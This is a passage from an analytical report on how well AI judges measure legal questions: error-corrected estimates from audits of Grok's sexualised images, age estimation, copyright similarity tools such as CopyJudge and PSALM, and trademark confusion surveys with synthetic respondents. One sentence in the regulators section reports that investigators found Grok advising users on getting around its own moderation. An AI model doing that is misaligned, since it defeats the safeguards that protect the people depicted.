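Suppose a model had produced the 101 flags, nobody had reviewed them, and the model had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.6%. These rates are invented, but they would be respectable for such a difficult task. The corrected share is

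$$\pi = \frac{0.00505 + 0.996 - 1}{0.90 + 0.996 - 1} = \frac{0.00105}{0.896} \approx 0.00117$$

That is about 23 images in the sample, or 5,400 in total instead of 23,000. The model would have caught 21 of those 23 and wrongly flagged 80 (0.4%) of the other 19,977.

With the same error rates, the estimate for all sexualised images rises from 3.0 million to 3.3 million. The increase comes from images the model missed, and false alarms would account for only 22 of the 12,995 flags. In the next table, sensitivity stays at 90% and only specificity varies.

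| Specificity | Sexualised images of children | All sexualised images |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 20,800 | 3.3 million |
| 99.8% | 15,700 | 3.3 million |
| 99.6% | 5,400 | 3.3 million |
| 99.5% | 260 | 3.3 million |

An auditor who wants to rely on unreviewed flags therefore needs to know the model's specificity to within about 0.1 percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the auditor needs to test the model on about 3,000 images without children and get no false alarms, so a check of 100 images is far too small.

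AI Forensics' finding that 6% of images showed public figures has the same weakness. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-made sexual images on the message board 4chan, also used a Gemini model to tell celebrities from other people, and the model was 88% accurate on 100 hand-labelled images. Bouchaud used a different prompt and probably a different version of Gemini, but a 12% error rate would mean twice as many misclassified images as images counted as showing public figures.

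### Whether people checked the 101 images

According to CCDH, an "AI-assisted process" identified the sexualised images of children, and people reviewed them to confirm that the person was clearly under 18. The 101 images appear to be those that passed this review. If so, and if the reviewers were right, the 101 include no false alarms and the fall to 5,400 doesn't apply.

The figure is still uncertain after the review. With only 101 images, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 19,000 to 28,000. People who check only flagged images also can't find the ones the model missed. If the model's sensitivity was 90%, the sample contained about 112 such images and the estimate should be nearly 26,000. Counting only children who are *clearly* under 18 also lowers the total. So does CCDH's effort to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material, if it led reviewers to skip some of the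 worst images.

CCDH's account of its method mentions manual review only for the images of children. But a spokesperson told the local news site SW Londoner that the estimates came from "a manually reviewed, representative sample" (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*), which sounds as if people had looked at all 20,000 images.

Human review also greatly reduced AI Forensics' count. Gemini classified people in 2% of the images, or about 400, as looking 18 or younger, but many of these images were not sexualised. Bouchaud examined them by hand and counted 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%, but the periods and definitions differ too much for either figure to disprove the other. AI Forensics' later brief describes the same 2% as people appearing "under 18", although the original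 category included 18-year-olds, who are adults.

Experience with a specialised classifier suggests that such reviews are necessary. In November 2026 OpenAI released a model that detects child sexual abuse images. At one company that tried it early, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material but did not confirm the other 28%, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

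One correction may not fit every group. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the same classifier flagged only 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3% for the other racial groups that OpenAI reported. An audit that corrected its total with an average sensitivity could get the total right and still greatly underestimate how many Black children were affected.

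### Apparent age and true age

None of the three audits published an error rate for age, and the Times didn't estimate age at all. Yet many of the people in the images were probably close to the boundary between minor and adult. In Bouchaud's sample, the median apparent age of the women was 22.5, and 92% looked younger than 30.

The best public evidence on age estimation comes from tests on photographs of real people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six face-analysis programs in 2024, and the most accurate was off by about three years on average on visa photographs. If its errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, the program will judge about one in seven 22-year-olds to be under 18. The false-alarm rate over a whole collection would be lower, because the collection would also include older people and images without people. Still, a specificity of 99.6%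 would be hard to reach when so many of the images show women in their early twenties. Age is probably harder to estimate from AI-edited pictures than from visa photographs, though newer models may be more accurate.

These tests compare a program's estimate with a person's true age. Apparent age is how old a person looks, which researchers usually measure by averaging many people's guesses. A model can match those guesses closely and still be wrong about true age, because some 17-year-olds look 22.

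Age-assurance laws concern a person's true age. The UK's Online Safety Act, for instance, requires pornography sites to establish whether their visitors are children. A site that uses face analysis can allow for errors by asking everyone who looks younger than 25 for identification. An adult whom the program misjudges can then prove their age with a passport, but an auditor looking at a Grok image has no identification to check.

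A person invented by Grok has no true age. British law on indecent images treats a computer-made picture as showing a child if it conveys that impression. The legal test for these images is therefore apparent age, which is what a model estimates when it predicts how old people will think someone looks.

Apparent age is not enough to identify a minor when the picture is an edited photograph of a real girl. Most of the examples Bouchaud describes began with teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves. A 17-year-old who looks 22 is still a minor, but both audits that judged age would have counted her as an adult. Editing can make this mistake more likely by giving a teenager an adult's body.

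### Sexualised images and unlawful images

The main US federal law on such images, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. The Act covers an AI-made image only if it shows an identifiable person and a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". The image must also show nudity, sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publication caused harm or was intended to.

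Most pictures of women in bikinis do not meet this definition, even if they are humiliating. Nobody knows how many of the 3 million images would meet it, because CCDH put images showing swimwear and images showing sexual fluids in the same category and had no information on consent.

CCDH's requirement that images be photorealistic comes closest to the reasonable-person test, but it is weaker. A picture like the one Musk shared on 31 December, of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it, can be photorealistic in style even though no reasonable person would take it for a photograph.

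The Act's wording also seems to concern the image rather than whether anybody was deceived. Viewers on X could see that Grok's account had posted the pictures, and many could see the request above them. That context matters under the EU definition of deep fakes, which depends on where and how people encounter the content, but arguably not under the Act, since a woman can suffer from a convincing nude image of herself even if everybody knows it is fake. If courts read the Act this way, a model judge could answer the question from the picture alone, which it can't do for the EU definition, but it would still have to predict which flaws a reasonable person would notice.

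The EU has banned AI nudification tools, which alter photographs of real people to make them appear undressed. The ban, an amendment to the AI Act, took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Since it targets tools rather than individual pictures, the natural way to show a breach is to test what a system produces on request and what its safeguards block. A count of public posts can support the case, but a large number of bikini pictures doesn't show that a tool will make people appear undressed.

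Sexualised images of children aren't necessarily illegal either. On 8 January, Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, which classifies child sexual abuse images in the UK, had found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 on the dark web, allegedly made with Grok. The foundation had found nothing as clearly illegal from the Grok chatbot on X. CCDH's figure of 23,000 includes children in swimwear, so it isn't an estimate of illegal images. The Star's *Baltimore sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok sexual 'deepfakes'* (2026) quotes Musk's statement that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". CCDH's figure doesn't refute that statement, and the dark-web images are much better evidence against it.

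### What regulators and litigants did with the estimates

Most of the official investigations began before the best-known totals were published. According to a timeline by AI Forensics, French authorities opened theirs on 2 January, three days before Bouchaud's report. By 14 January, the British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general were also investigating, the European Commission had ordered X to keep its documents about Grok, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked the chatbot. The Times and CCDH published their estimates on 22 January.

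A *Class Action Complaint* (2026) filed the next day quoted both totals. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, and Virginia's complaint cites CCDH's estimate, including the figure for children, according to AiSeek's *Virginia suit cites more than 20,000 images of children* (2026).

The estimates lost some of their caveats when they were repeated. An entry in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) calls all 3 million images non-consensual, a claim CCDH had expressly declined to make. The entry carries a notice that AI wrote it.

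The Virginia and Oregon cases don't depend on the exact number of images. According to the Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, Virginia accuses SpaceX of promoting Grok and X as safe while failing to prevent sexualised images of people who had not consented. To prove that, the state needs evidence about the company's safeguards and its promises to users. State investigators tried Grok and found that its moderation was inconsistent and that it gave advice on getting around that moderation. The difference between 1.8 million and 3 million images would matter if a court set a penalty for each unlawful image, but the court would need a count based on the legal definition.

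Such a count would be difficult for outsiders. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch into AI-made sexual images on the platform. A regulator that can demand the data could draw a random sample of images, with their prompts and original photographs, and have people check some of those the model did not flag.

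## Substantial similarity in copyright

A copy can infringe copyright even if it is not exact. American courts usually ask whether two works are substantially similar in their protected parts. Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. Anyone may photograph a jazz trumpeter, for example, but a photographer can object if someone copies the lighting, pose and framing of a particular portrait.

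Substantial similarity therefore requires a legal decision about which parts of a work are protected and a perceptual judgment of how alike the works seem. Different people often make these two decisions.

### The American tests

Federal appeals courts in different regions, called circuits, use different tests. Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, describe three main ones.

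The ordinary observer test comes from a 1946 decision of the Second Circuit, which covers New York. The court first asks whether the defendant copied from the work at all, and then whether the copying went too far, which depends on the impression of an ordinary observer. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) quotes a formulation under which two works are similar if an observer who wasn't looking for differences would overlook them and "regard their aesthetic appeal as the same". The legal scholar Mark Lemley argues that courts bring in experts for the wrong question, because ordinary people can detect copying but may need expert help to decide whether it was improper.

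The abstraction-filtration-comparison test comes from a dispute about software. The court breaks the work into levels, from its general purpose to its details. It then filters out whatever copyright doesn't protect, such as ideas, elements dictated by efficiency and material in the public domain, and compares the rest. The Tenth Circuit uses this test for all kinds of works.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, splits the comparison into two tests. The extrinsic test objectively compares protected elements, and experts can help. A judge can end a case at this stage without a trial, as one did in a suit against Paramount. The Ninth Circuit upheld that result in January 2026, in a decision discussed in Hong's *Top Gun and all that jazz*. If the case goes to trial, the jury also applies the intrinsic test, comparing the works as a whole without expert help. This test goes back to a 1970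 case about greeting cards. Most elements of the cards, such as common phrases, were not protected individually, but the court found the cards similar "in total concept and feel", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test*.

The intrinsic test is now in doubt. The tattoo artist Kat Von D traced Jeffrey Sedlik's photograph of Miles Davis to make a tattoo for a friend, and a jury found the tattoo not substantially similar to the photograph. Three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the verdict in January 2026, but two of them sharply criticised the test (Morgan Lewis, *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit’s Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions*, 2026). In June the court vacated that decision and agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel (Bloomberg Law, *Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win to Face Full 9th Circuit Review*, 2026).

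### The European test

In a December 2025 ruling on applied art, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that infringement depends on whether creative elements of the protected work reappear "in a recognisable manner" in the other work. According to IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025), it is irrelevant whether the two works make the same overall visual impression. A jury's holistic comparison would therefore be the wrong test in the EU. Even a small borrowed part can infringe if it embodies the author's creative choices. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Creativity You Can Use* that scholars and practitioners are unsure how to apply the recognisability test.

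### CopyJudge

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, built a model judge for AI-generated images based on the abstraction-filtration-comparison test. It compares an image with a protected one in four steps, all of which used OpenAI's GPT-4o in the main experiments:

1. A model describes the composition, themes, colours, textures and distinctive elements of both images in words.
2. Another model removes elements that are probably not protected, such as generic concepts and common patterns, and lists what is left.
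3. Three models look at the images and the filtered lists, along with examples that people have scored. Each gives a similarity score from 0 to 1, its confidence and a reason. The models then read each other's answers and may change their own, until their scores are close together or they have gone through five rounds.
4. A final judge combines the scores and reasons into one score. If it exceeds a cut-off, the image counts as infringing.

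The researchers tested this on three sets of images. The largest, D-Rep, came from *Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models* (2024). People had rated how closely its AI images replicated existing ones, from 0 (no replication) to 5 (total replication). Liu and colleagues counted a rating of 4 or 5 as infringement. The other two sets contained AI images based on ten cartoon characters and ten famous artworks. For each character or artwork, the researchers picked one infringing and one non-infringing image from each of three image generators.

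The CopyJudge paper compares its method with five automatic similarity measures, three of which appear below. The pixel measure adds up differences between corresponding pixels, SSCD is a network trained to recognise altered copies, and PDF-Emb is a network trained on 36,000 other pairs from D-Rep. The last two rows, which are not from the paper, show what a judge would score without looking at the images. Each cell gives accuracy, then F1, in percent.

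| Method | D-Rep (4,000 pairs) | Cartoon characters (60 images) | Artworks (60 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyJudge | 76 / 51 | 92 / 91 | 93 / 93 |
| PDF-Emb | 80 / 57 | 62 / 72 | 82 / 81 |
| SSCD | 44 / 44 | 58 / 71 | 90 / 90 |
| Pixel differences | 27 / 42 | 52 / 67 | 50 / 67 |
| Flag every image | 27 / 42 | 50 / 67 | 50 / 67 |
| Flag no image | 73 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 50 / 0 |

On D-Rep, CopyJudge's accuracy is only about 2.5 percentage points higher than that of a judge that never finds infringement. Going by its scores, it caught just under half of the pairs people had rated 4 or 5, and slightly more than half of its flags were correct. The pixel measure is a weak baseline. It did no better than flagging every pair, partly because the researchers set each method's cut-off to maximise F1.

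The results on the smaller sets look much better, but the researchers picked these images by hand, so they are likely to be clear examples. On artworks, CopyJudge got only two more images right than SSCD. Its advantage on cartoon characters is large, probably because a character can appear in a new pose and setting that share few visual details with the original.

### Who supplied the labels

None of the labels came from a court. D-Rep's raters judged replication, which differs from infringement because someone who replicates a photograph of a plain white cup may have copied nothing that copyright protects. For the characters and artworks, the researchers themselves decided which images infringed.

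These labels can be far from the law. At least eight of the ten artworks, including the *Mona Lisa*, *The Birth of Venus* and *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, are so old that anyone may copy them. A correct filter would remove everything in those works, so CopyJudge would have scored worse on this set if it had applied the law properly.

CopyJudge also reports how much each part of its system contributes, using 200 pairs from D-Rep. A single GPT-4o model had an F1 of 42. Added separately, debate raised this to 43, abstraction and filtering to 45, and examples scored by people to 48. The full system reached 52. The examples of how people rate replication helped more than the steps modelled on a court's reasoning, which makes sense because the labels measure replication.

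CopyJudge's filtering step also conflicts with the 1970 greeting card case that Liu and colleagues cite for the substantial similarity standard. The cards in that case were similar because of how they combined mostly unprotected elements. A filter that removes such elements one at a time could leave almost nothing to compare. Courts can avoid this by protecting an original selection and arrangement even when the individual elements are unprotected, but CopyJudge's filtering prompt doesn't mention arrangement.

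### One pair through filtering and comparison

One failure that Liu and colleagues report involves two scenes from *The Wizard of Oz*, both showing characters on a yellow brick road heading towards a city. Suppose the source image is a still from the 1939 film. The film remains under copyright in the United States, but L. Frank Baum's book, published in 1900, is in the public domain there.

| Shared element | After filtering |
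|---|---|
| Yellow brick road | Removed, because it comes from the book |
| Group of travellers heading for a city | Removed, because it comes from the book |
| Characters' costumes and make-up | Kept if the designs are the film's own |
| Framing and arrangement of the figures | Kept if it is more than a standard way to show people on a road |

The comparison now depends on the last two rows. If the AI image has its own costumes and a different camera angle, the two images share little that is protected. If it reproduces the film's Tin Man and the arrangement of the shot, the studio has a serious claim.

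People rated this pair 2 out of 5, but CopyJudge gave it 4.3, above the infringement cut-off of 4. Its explanation mentioned the character designs but also relied on the road leading to a city, an element the filter should have removed. CopyJudge had no information about the book's copyright, and its filtering prompt only told it to identify elements that were "likely unprotectable". To filter correctly, a model needs the work's history as well as the image.

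Another failure shows that a written explanation is not a reliable safeguard. CopyJudge gave a score of 4.0 to two pictures of colourful streets that people had rated 1, even though its explanation was that the pictures probably showed a common cultural scene, which made infringement less likely.

### Characters that only look similar

*Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested seven vision-language models on harder images. The researchers generated 200 images each for Iron Man, Batman, Spider-Man, Superman and Super Mario, including lookalikes that share some of the character's features. Ten people who knew the characters labelled the 50 most ambiguous images, deciding by majority vote whether each figure resembled the character. The researchers acknowledge that this is not a legal judgment.

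The models caught most of the infringing images but also flagged many lookalikes. For example, Claude 3.5 had a recall of 100% for every character when it got no examples:

| | Spider-Man | Batman | Iron Man | Superman | Super Mario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images labelled infringing | 41% | 51% | 44% | 53% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5's precision | 42% | 51% | 43% | 55% | 64% |

Claude 3.5 barely distinguished the characters from the lookalikes, since flagging every image would have given almost the same precision. Labelled examples raised its precision to between 44% and 75%. Newer models would probably do better, but CopyJudge got 92% of its cartoon images right using GPT-4o, which also did poorly on this test. The difficulty of the images probably explains part of this difference, though CopyJudge also had a reference image to compare and a cut-off chosen to suit the data.

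The researchers asked GPT-4o mini about its false alarms, and its answers included features such as golden armour, a moustache and a red cape. But the researchers had asked for "a plausible reason" why the image was a violation, so the answers don't reliably show what caused the original mistakes.

### PSALM

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) presents PSALM, a model judge for text, based on EU law. Six of its ten evaluators measure similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, sequence of scenes and the fictional world. The other four assess whether a text might count as parody, pastiche or quotation, and how much of it consists of stock elements.

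Each evaluator splits its question into parts. For narrative voice, a model separately compares the point of view, the narrator's distance from the characters and four other features. It then weighs these results and picks one of five verdicts, scored 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, from "clearly different" to "near-identical". Point of view and distance together make up about 45% of the weight. The researchers chose the weights themselves and say other legal scholars might reasonably choose different ones.

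PSALM's validation used 50 pairs of texts, five for each evaluator, written to represent different levels of similarity. GPT-5-nano judged each pair five times. Every evaluator came within 0.1 of the intended score at least 92% of the time. The character similarity and pastiche evaluators were the least accurate, and their largest errors were on pairs with an intended score of 0.8, the second-highest level.

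Scharrenberg and Sun call the results evidence "of measurement stability, not of legal validity", because they designed the pairs to be typical examples of each level. The test shows that the model applies the instructions as the researchers intended, but not that a lawyer or court would agree with PSALM about a real dispute. They recommend using PSALM to detect very high or very low similarity rather than to decide borderline cases.

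They then used PSALM to study whether a small Llama model picks up an author's style. They trained it on modern Dutch and English translations of passages from Dutch literature published before 1900. On one part of the English data, its average style score rose from 0.18 to 1.00. However, the model was now reproducing the passages almost word for word, and a verbatim copy has the same style as the original.

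In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers trained the model to forget some of the works, and it no longer reproduced any of those passages exactly. Scores for style and narrative voice fell to roughly 0.25 to 0.35, still above the 0.18 in English and 0.08 in Dutch measured before any training on the books. Some stylistic similarity therefore seems to have survived, although 0.3 on this scale means only "somewhat different".

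Even an accurate style score would not establish infringement, because copyright doesn't protect a style as such. PSALM also fits poorly with the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling because it combines many features into an overall degree of similarity, while the Court asks whether particular creative elements are recognisable. A novel that borrows one distinctive scene could infringe even if it scores low on everything else.

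### Measuring novelty instead of impressions

Scheffler and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't imitate an observer. It asks how much easier the original work made it to produce the new one. The plaintiff writes the shortest computer program *P* that can produce the new work *y* with access to the original work *x*. The defendant writes the shortest program *R* that can produce *y* without the protected parts of *x*. Both may use agreed background material *b* for free, including facts and the unprotected parts of both works. The similarity is the difference in cost:

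$$\text{similarity} = C(R, y \mid b) - C(P, y \mid b, x)$$

*C* is the length of the program in bits plus the logarithm of its running time, which penalizes programs that try every possibility. Suppose it takes 5,000 bits to specify a poster from scratch but only 800 with the original at hand. The similarity is the difference, 4,200 bits. If having the original reduces *C* by only 50 bits, the new poster derives very little from it.

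The researchers applied this reasoning by hand to well-known American cases and reached the same results as the courts. In one, 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in a telephone directory were identical to listings in an older directory. Names and numbers are facts, and alphabetical order isn't original, so both programs are given all of this and the similarity is close to zero. In another, a jeweller complained about a similar bee-shaped pin. A short program can fit jewels of different sizes onto a bee, so even an identical arrangement would have saved few bits.

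The measure can detect copying disguised by translation or reordering, which simple text comparisons miss. But the parties or the court must still decide which elements are protected, which is often the hardest part. The framework also sets no cut-off for infringement. No method can calculate the shortest possible program in general, so the result depends on how good each side's programs are. The agreement with past cases is weak evidence because the researchers knew the outcomes when they decided what counted as background.

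### Measuring similarity by description length

Achille, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding*, measure how detailed a description must be before it distinguishes two images. "Red car" fits a Fiat 500 and a Ferrari equally well, but a longer description of one no longer fits the other. For each level of detail *C*, a model finds the best descriptions of both images. Let $\Delta_{2\to1}(C)$ be how much worse the second image's description fits the first image than the first image's own description does, and $\Delta_{1\to2}(C)$ the reverse. The distance is their average:

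$$d(C) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\Delta_{2\to1}(C) + \Delta_{1\to2}(C)\bigr)$$

Adding up the distances at each level of detail, up to a chosen maximum, gives a single number. On a standard set of image pairs, this number had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.72 for CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model.

Copyright infringement, however, requires similarity in protected expression, not just general similarity. Short descriptions mostly capture ideas, which anyone may use, while expression lies in the details. Achille and colleagues found that their measure matched human ratings best when they limited the descriptions to a fairly low level of detail. The setting that best predicts those ratings may therefore give the most weight to what copyright doesn't protect. The full curve could be more useful to a court than the single number because it shows whether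 the similarity persists once the descriptions become specific.

The researchers also prove that no measure of this kind is uniquely correct. If the descriptions can be arbitrary computer programs, the distance between any two images is zero, so someone has to restrict which descriptions are allowed, and that choice can change the result. In their example, a pointillist painting of Notre-Dame is closer to a photograph of the cathedral if the model describes content, but closer to a pointillist painting of a boat if it describes style.

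### Why disputes tend to be borderline

If two works are nearly identical or have almost nothing in common, a judge can make many mistakes about which elements are protected and still reach the right result. In a borderline case, one such mistake can decide the outcome. Likewise, a small error in a similarity score matters only if the score is near the cut-off.

Lawsuits that reach trial tend to involve borderline pairs, because the parties usually settle if they agree on who would win. In a simple version of this argument, which George Priest and Benjamin Klein developed in 1984, the plaintiff expects to win with probability $p_1$, the defendant thinks the plaintiff's chance is $p_2$, the claim is worth *J*, and a trial would cost them $c_1$ and $c_2$. A settlement can leave both better off unless

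$$(p_1 - p_2)\,J > c_1 + c_2$$

If a claim is worth $500,000 and a trial would cost each side $100,000, the two sides should go to trial only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 40 percentage points. They are unlikely to disagree that much about an obvious copy. Parties can also dispute other issues, such as fair use, so not every trial involves a close question of similarity.

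This selection can make a model's reported accuracy misleading. Suppose a model is right about 98% of clear pairs and 60% of borderline ones. If a company uses it to screen AI images and 95% of the pairs are clear, it will be right 96% of the time. If 80% of the pairs that go to trial are borderline, its accuracy on trial pairs will be only 68%.

### Missing evidence on people and decided cases

Nobody can say how good 68% is without knowing how consistently people judge the same pairs, and there seems to be little direct evidence on this. Achille and colleagues write that judges and juries vary considerably, but they don't measure the variation. In the study of lookalike characters, ten people labeled each ambiguous image, but the paper doesn't report how much they agreed. Jury verdicts don't help much either. Normally only one jury compares the works, so the Miles Davis verdict doesn't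 show how many other juries would have agreed.

Tests on decided cases are also scarce. Scheffler and colleagues worked through their cases by hand, and neither CopyJudge nor PSALM was tested on a collection of court decisions. Such a test would be hard to design because the models may have read about famous cases during training, so a correct answer could come from memory. The verdict may also have depended on an issue other than substantial similarity, or on a legal test that only some circuits use.

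A better study would test the two steps of the courts' analysis separately. Copyright lawyers, given the history of the works, could check the model's list of protected elements for each pair. Several lay panels could then compare the same works under jury instructions, and a replacement test could show whether the model agrees with them as well as another juror would. The pairs should come from recent disputes, including settled ones, and include enough borderline cases to measure accuracy on those separately.

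## Likelihood of confusion in trademark law

Little evidence exists on how consistently people judge whether two works are similar, but parties in trademark disputes often hire experts to survey consumers. A company infringes a trademark if an appreciable number of reasonably careful buyers are likely to think that the trademark's owner makes the company's product or is affiliated with it. This standard concerns a real population of buyers, so a survey can estimate what share of them is confused.

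A survey can support a finding of infringement even when fewer than half of respondents are confused. *Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law* (Beebe, Germano and colleagues, 2023) reports that a result of about 25% would usually support such a finding and one of about 16% usually would not, though some courts have accepted less than 18%. Courts also weigh other factors, such as how similar the marks are and how closely related the goods are.

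### How a survey measures confusion

Experts mostly use two survey formats to measure confusion. In an Eveready survey, named after the battery brand, respondents see only the defendant's product and say who puts it out, whether that company is connected with any other, and whether another company approved or sponsored the product. Anyone who names the plaintiff in any answer counts as confused. In a Squirt survey, named after the soft drink, respondents see both parties' products and say whether the same company puts them out. This format suits plaintiffs whose brands few people could name unprompted, but critics object that it makes people compare marks they might never have noticed.

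Some people would name the plaintiff whatever the label said, perhaps because they know no other company in the business. The expert therefore shows a control group a similar product without the disputed element and subtracts that group's result. The difference is the net confusion. Suppose a brewery called Northgate sues the maker of Northgale cider, and its expert shows 200 cider drinkers a Northgale can and another 200 the same can with the name Westhaven:

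| | Saw Northgale | Saw Westhaven |
|---|---|---|
| Named the Northgate brewery | 50 (25%) | 22 (11%) |
| Did not | 150 (75%) | 178 (89%) |

Net confusion is 25 − 11 = 14%. Its 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{200} + \frac{0.11 \times 0.89}{200}} \approx 7.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

The true figure could therefore plausibly be between about 7% and 21%. Northgate would probably lose at the lower end and might win at the upper end. The net confusion figure also depends on the choice of control. If the control can had said "Northfield", more of the control group might have named Northgate, which would have lowered the figure.

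### Weaknesses of confusion surveys

Courts have called the Eveready survey format the gold standard, but small changes in its wording can decide a case. *Fixing Ever-Ready* (DeRosia, 2019) reviewed twenty surveys by prominent experts and tested variants of their questions in four experiments. The choice of variant could easily move the result across the courts' usual threshold. Since plaintiffs commission about two-thirds of the surveys in infringement disputes, this flexibility probably inflates measured confusion more often than it reduces it. DeRosia proposes two standard wordings, one for plaintiffs and one for defendants, each slightly unfavorable to the party that uses it.

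Another problem is that many respondents are guessing. When a company applied to register WINEBUD as a trademark for wine, the brewer of Budweiser objected. Its expert counted 24% of 400 respondents as confused, and the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, which decides disputes over registration, ruled that confusion was likely. Beebe and colleagues put similar questions to 1,034 wine buyers and also asked how sure they were of their answers. By the expert's definition, 183 of them were confused:

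| How likely they thought their answer was correct | People | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| No idea, just guessing | 81 | 7.8% |
| Somewhat likely | 64 | 6.2% |
| Very likely | 36 | 3.5% |
| Definitely | 2 | 0.2% |
| Total | 183 | 17.7% |

The researchers emphasise the 3.7% who were very or completely sure. This is a strict standard, because a shopper who thinks it somewhat likely that Budweiser makes the wine may still buy it for that reason. The figure rises to 9.9% if they exclude only the people who said they were guessing. The experiment had no control group. A control would have let the researchers subtract people who name Budweiser's brewer for any drink, but not those who guessed Budweiser because they noticed "bud" in the name.

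People guess partly because a survey seems to call for an answer. In a 2023 commentary in The Trademark Reporter, the same researchers imagine a survey about AJAX, a well-known cleanser, and AJAR, a new and unknown one. Respondents can't know whether the same company makes both, so most should answer "don't know", but in practice few people choose that option.

Weakly held beliefs may also make surveys hard to replicate. In a dispute over whether "Pretzel Crisps" is a brand or a generic name, an expert's survey found that 55% of people thought it was a brand. When Beebe and colleagues asked 81 people the same question, only 27% thought it was a brand. The two surveys gave similar results for clearer terms such as "macadamia nuts".

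Respondents may also misunderstand an undefined word such as "affiliation", as in the example of Poppi and Sprite. The statute itself is confusing because it uses "association" in two senses, as Tushnet (2026) points out in *WIPIP, BU Panel 1*, notes on a February conference. In the provision on confusion, the word means a relationship between companies, which people can be wrong about, but in the provision on famous marks it means a mental link, such as thinking of Nike on seeing the name Nikepal.

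Tushnet, Christopher Sprigman and Stephan Tontrup want to try a short training module that explains the terms, and an answer option for products that merely refer to the trademark owner. However, another scholar at the conference had tried to define "tarnishment" (harm to a famous mark's reputation) at the start of a pilot study and lost a third of the respondents.

Asking the same thing repeatedly can also produce the desired answer. Tushnet cites a survey that asked three times what people thought of aluminium in antacids, until 45% said it was bad for them. The court gave the survey little weight. In a 2023 case about a dog toy that parodied a whiskey bottle, Justice Sotomayor urged "particular caution" with surveys about parodies, because a cleverly designed survey may itself prompt confusion (Finnegan's *Can Brain Scans Build on Consumer Surveys in IP Disputes*).

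This complicates any test of a model judge, because a model that applied the legal meaning of "affiliation" might correctly give a different answer from a survey.

### How synthetic respondents are made

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence that synthetic respondents can stand in for people. The researchers, who work for Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs, had the results of 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated how likely they were to buy new personal care products. For each synthetic respondent, they gave a model demographic details such as age and income, showed it a picture describing the product, and asked about its intention to buy.

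When the researchers asked for a number from 1 to 5, the models nearly always chose 3, while most people had chosen 4 or 5. The researchers then let the models answer in a sentence or two and converted the text into a rating. They compared each answer's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with the embeddings of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. Each rating received a probability proportional to the similarity, so an ambivalent answer counts partly as a 3 and partly as a 4.

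They measured success in two ways. First, they checked whether the synthetic panel gave high average ratings to the same products as people did. Because human averages contain random error, the researchers repeatedly split the human respondents in half, measured how well the two halves' averages correlated, and expressed the models' correlation as a share of that figure. Second, they scored how closely the distribution of synthetic ratings within a survey matched the human distribution, with a score of 1 meaning the two were identical.

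| Method | Share of attainable correlation | Similarity of distributions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o gives a number | 80% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o writes an answer, and a second copy rates it | 85% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o writes an answer, and embeddings rate it | 90% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with embeddings, no demographic details | 50% | 0.91 |

The last row shows why a realistic distribution is weak evidence. People liked nearly all of these products, with average ratings close to 4, so a model that rates every product highly matches the distribution but gives the company little help in choosing which product to launch.

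Reaching 90% of the attainable correlation is useful for choosing between toothpastes, but a court in a trademark case needs to know what proportion of people are confused. The similarity score is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A score of 0.88 therefore means that at some point on the scale, the share of people at or below that rating was typically off by 12 percentage points, which is almost as large as the entire net confusion in the Northgate example.

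Confusion also differs from purchase intent because it is a mistake about a fact. A model's training data may include who owns a brand, and even the decision in the dispute. To assess confusion, the model would have to disregard that information and predict the mistakes of people who don't have it. Maier and colleagues didn't test whether models can do this, and neither did the two survey studies described next.

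### Tests against other human surveys

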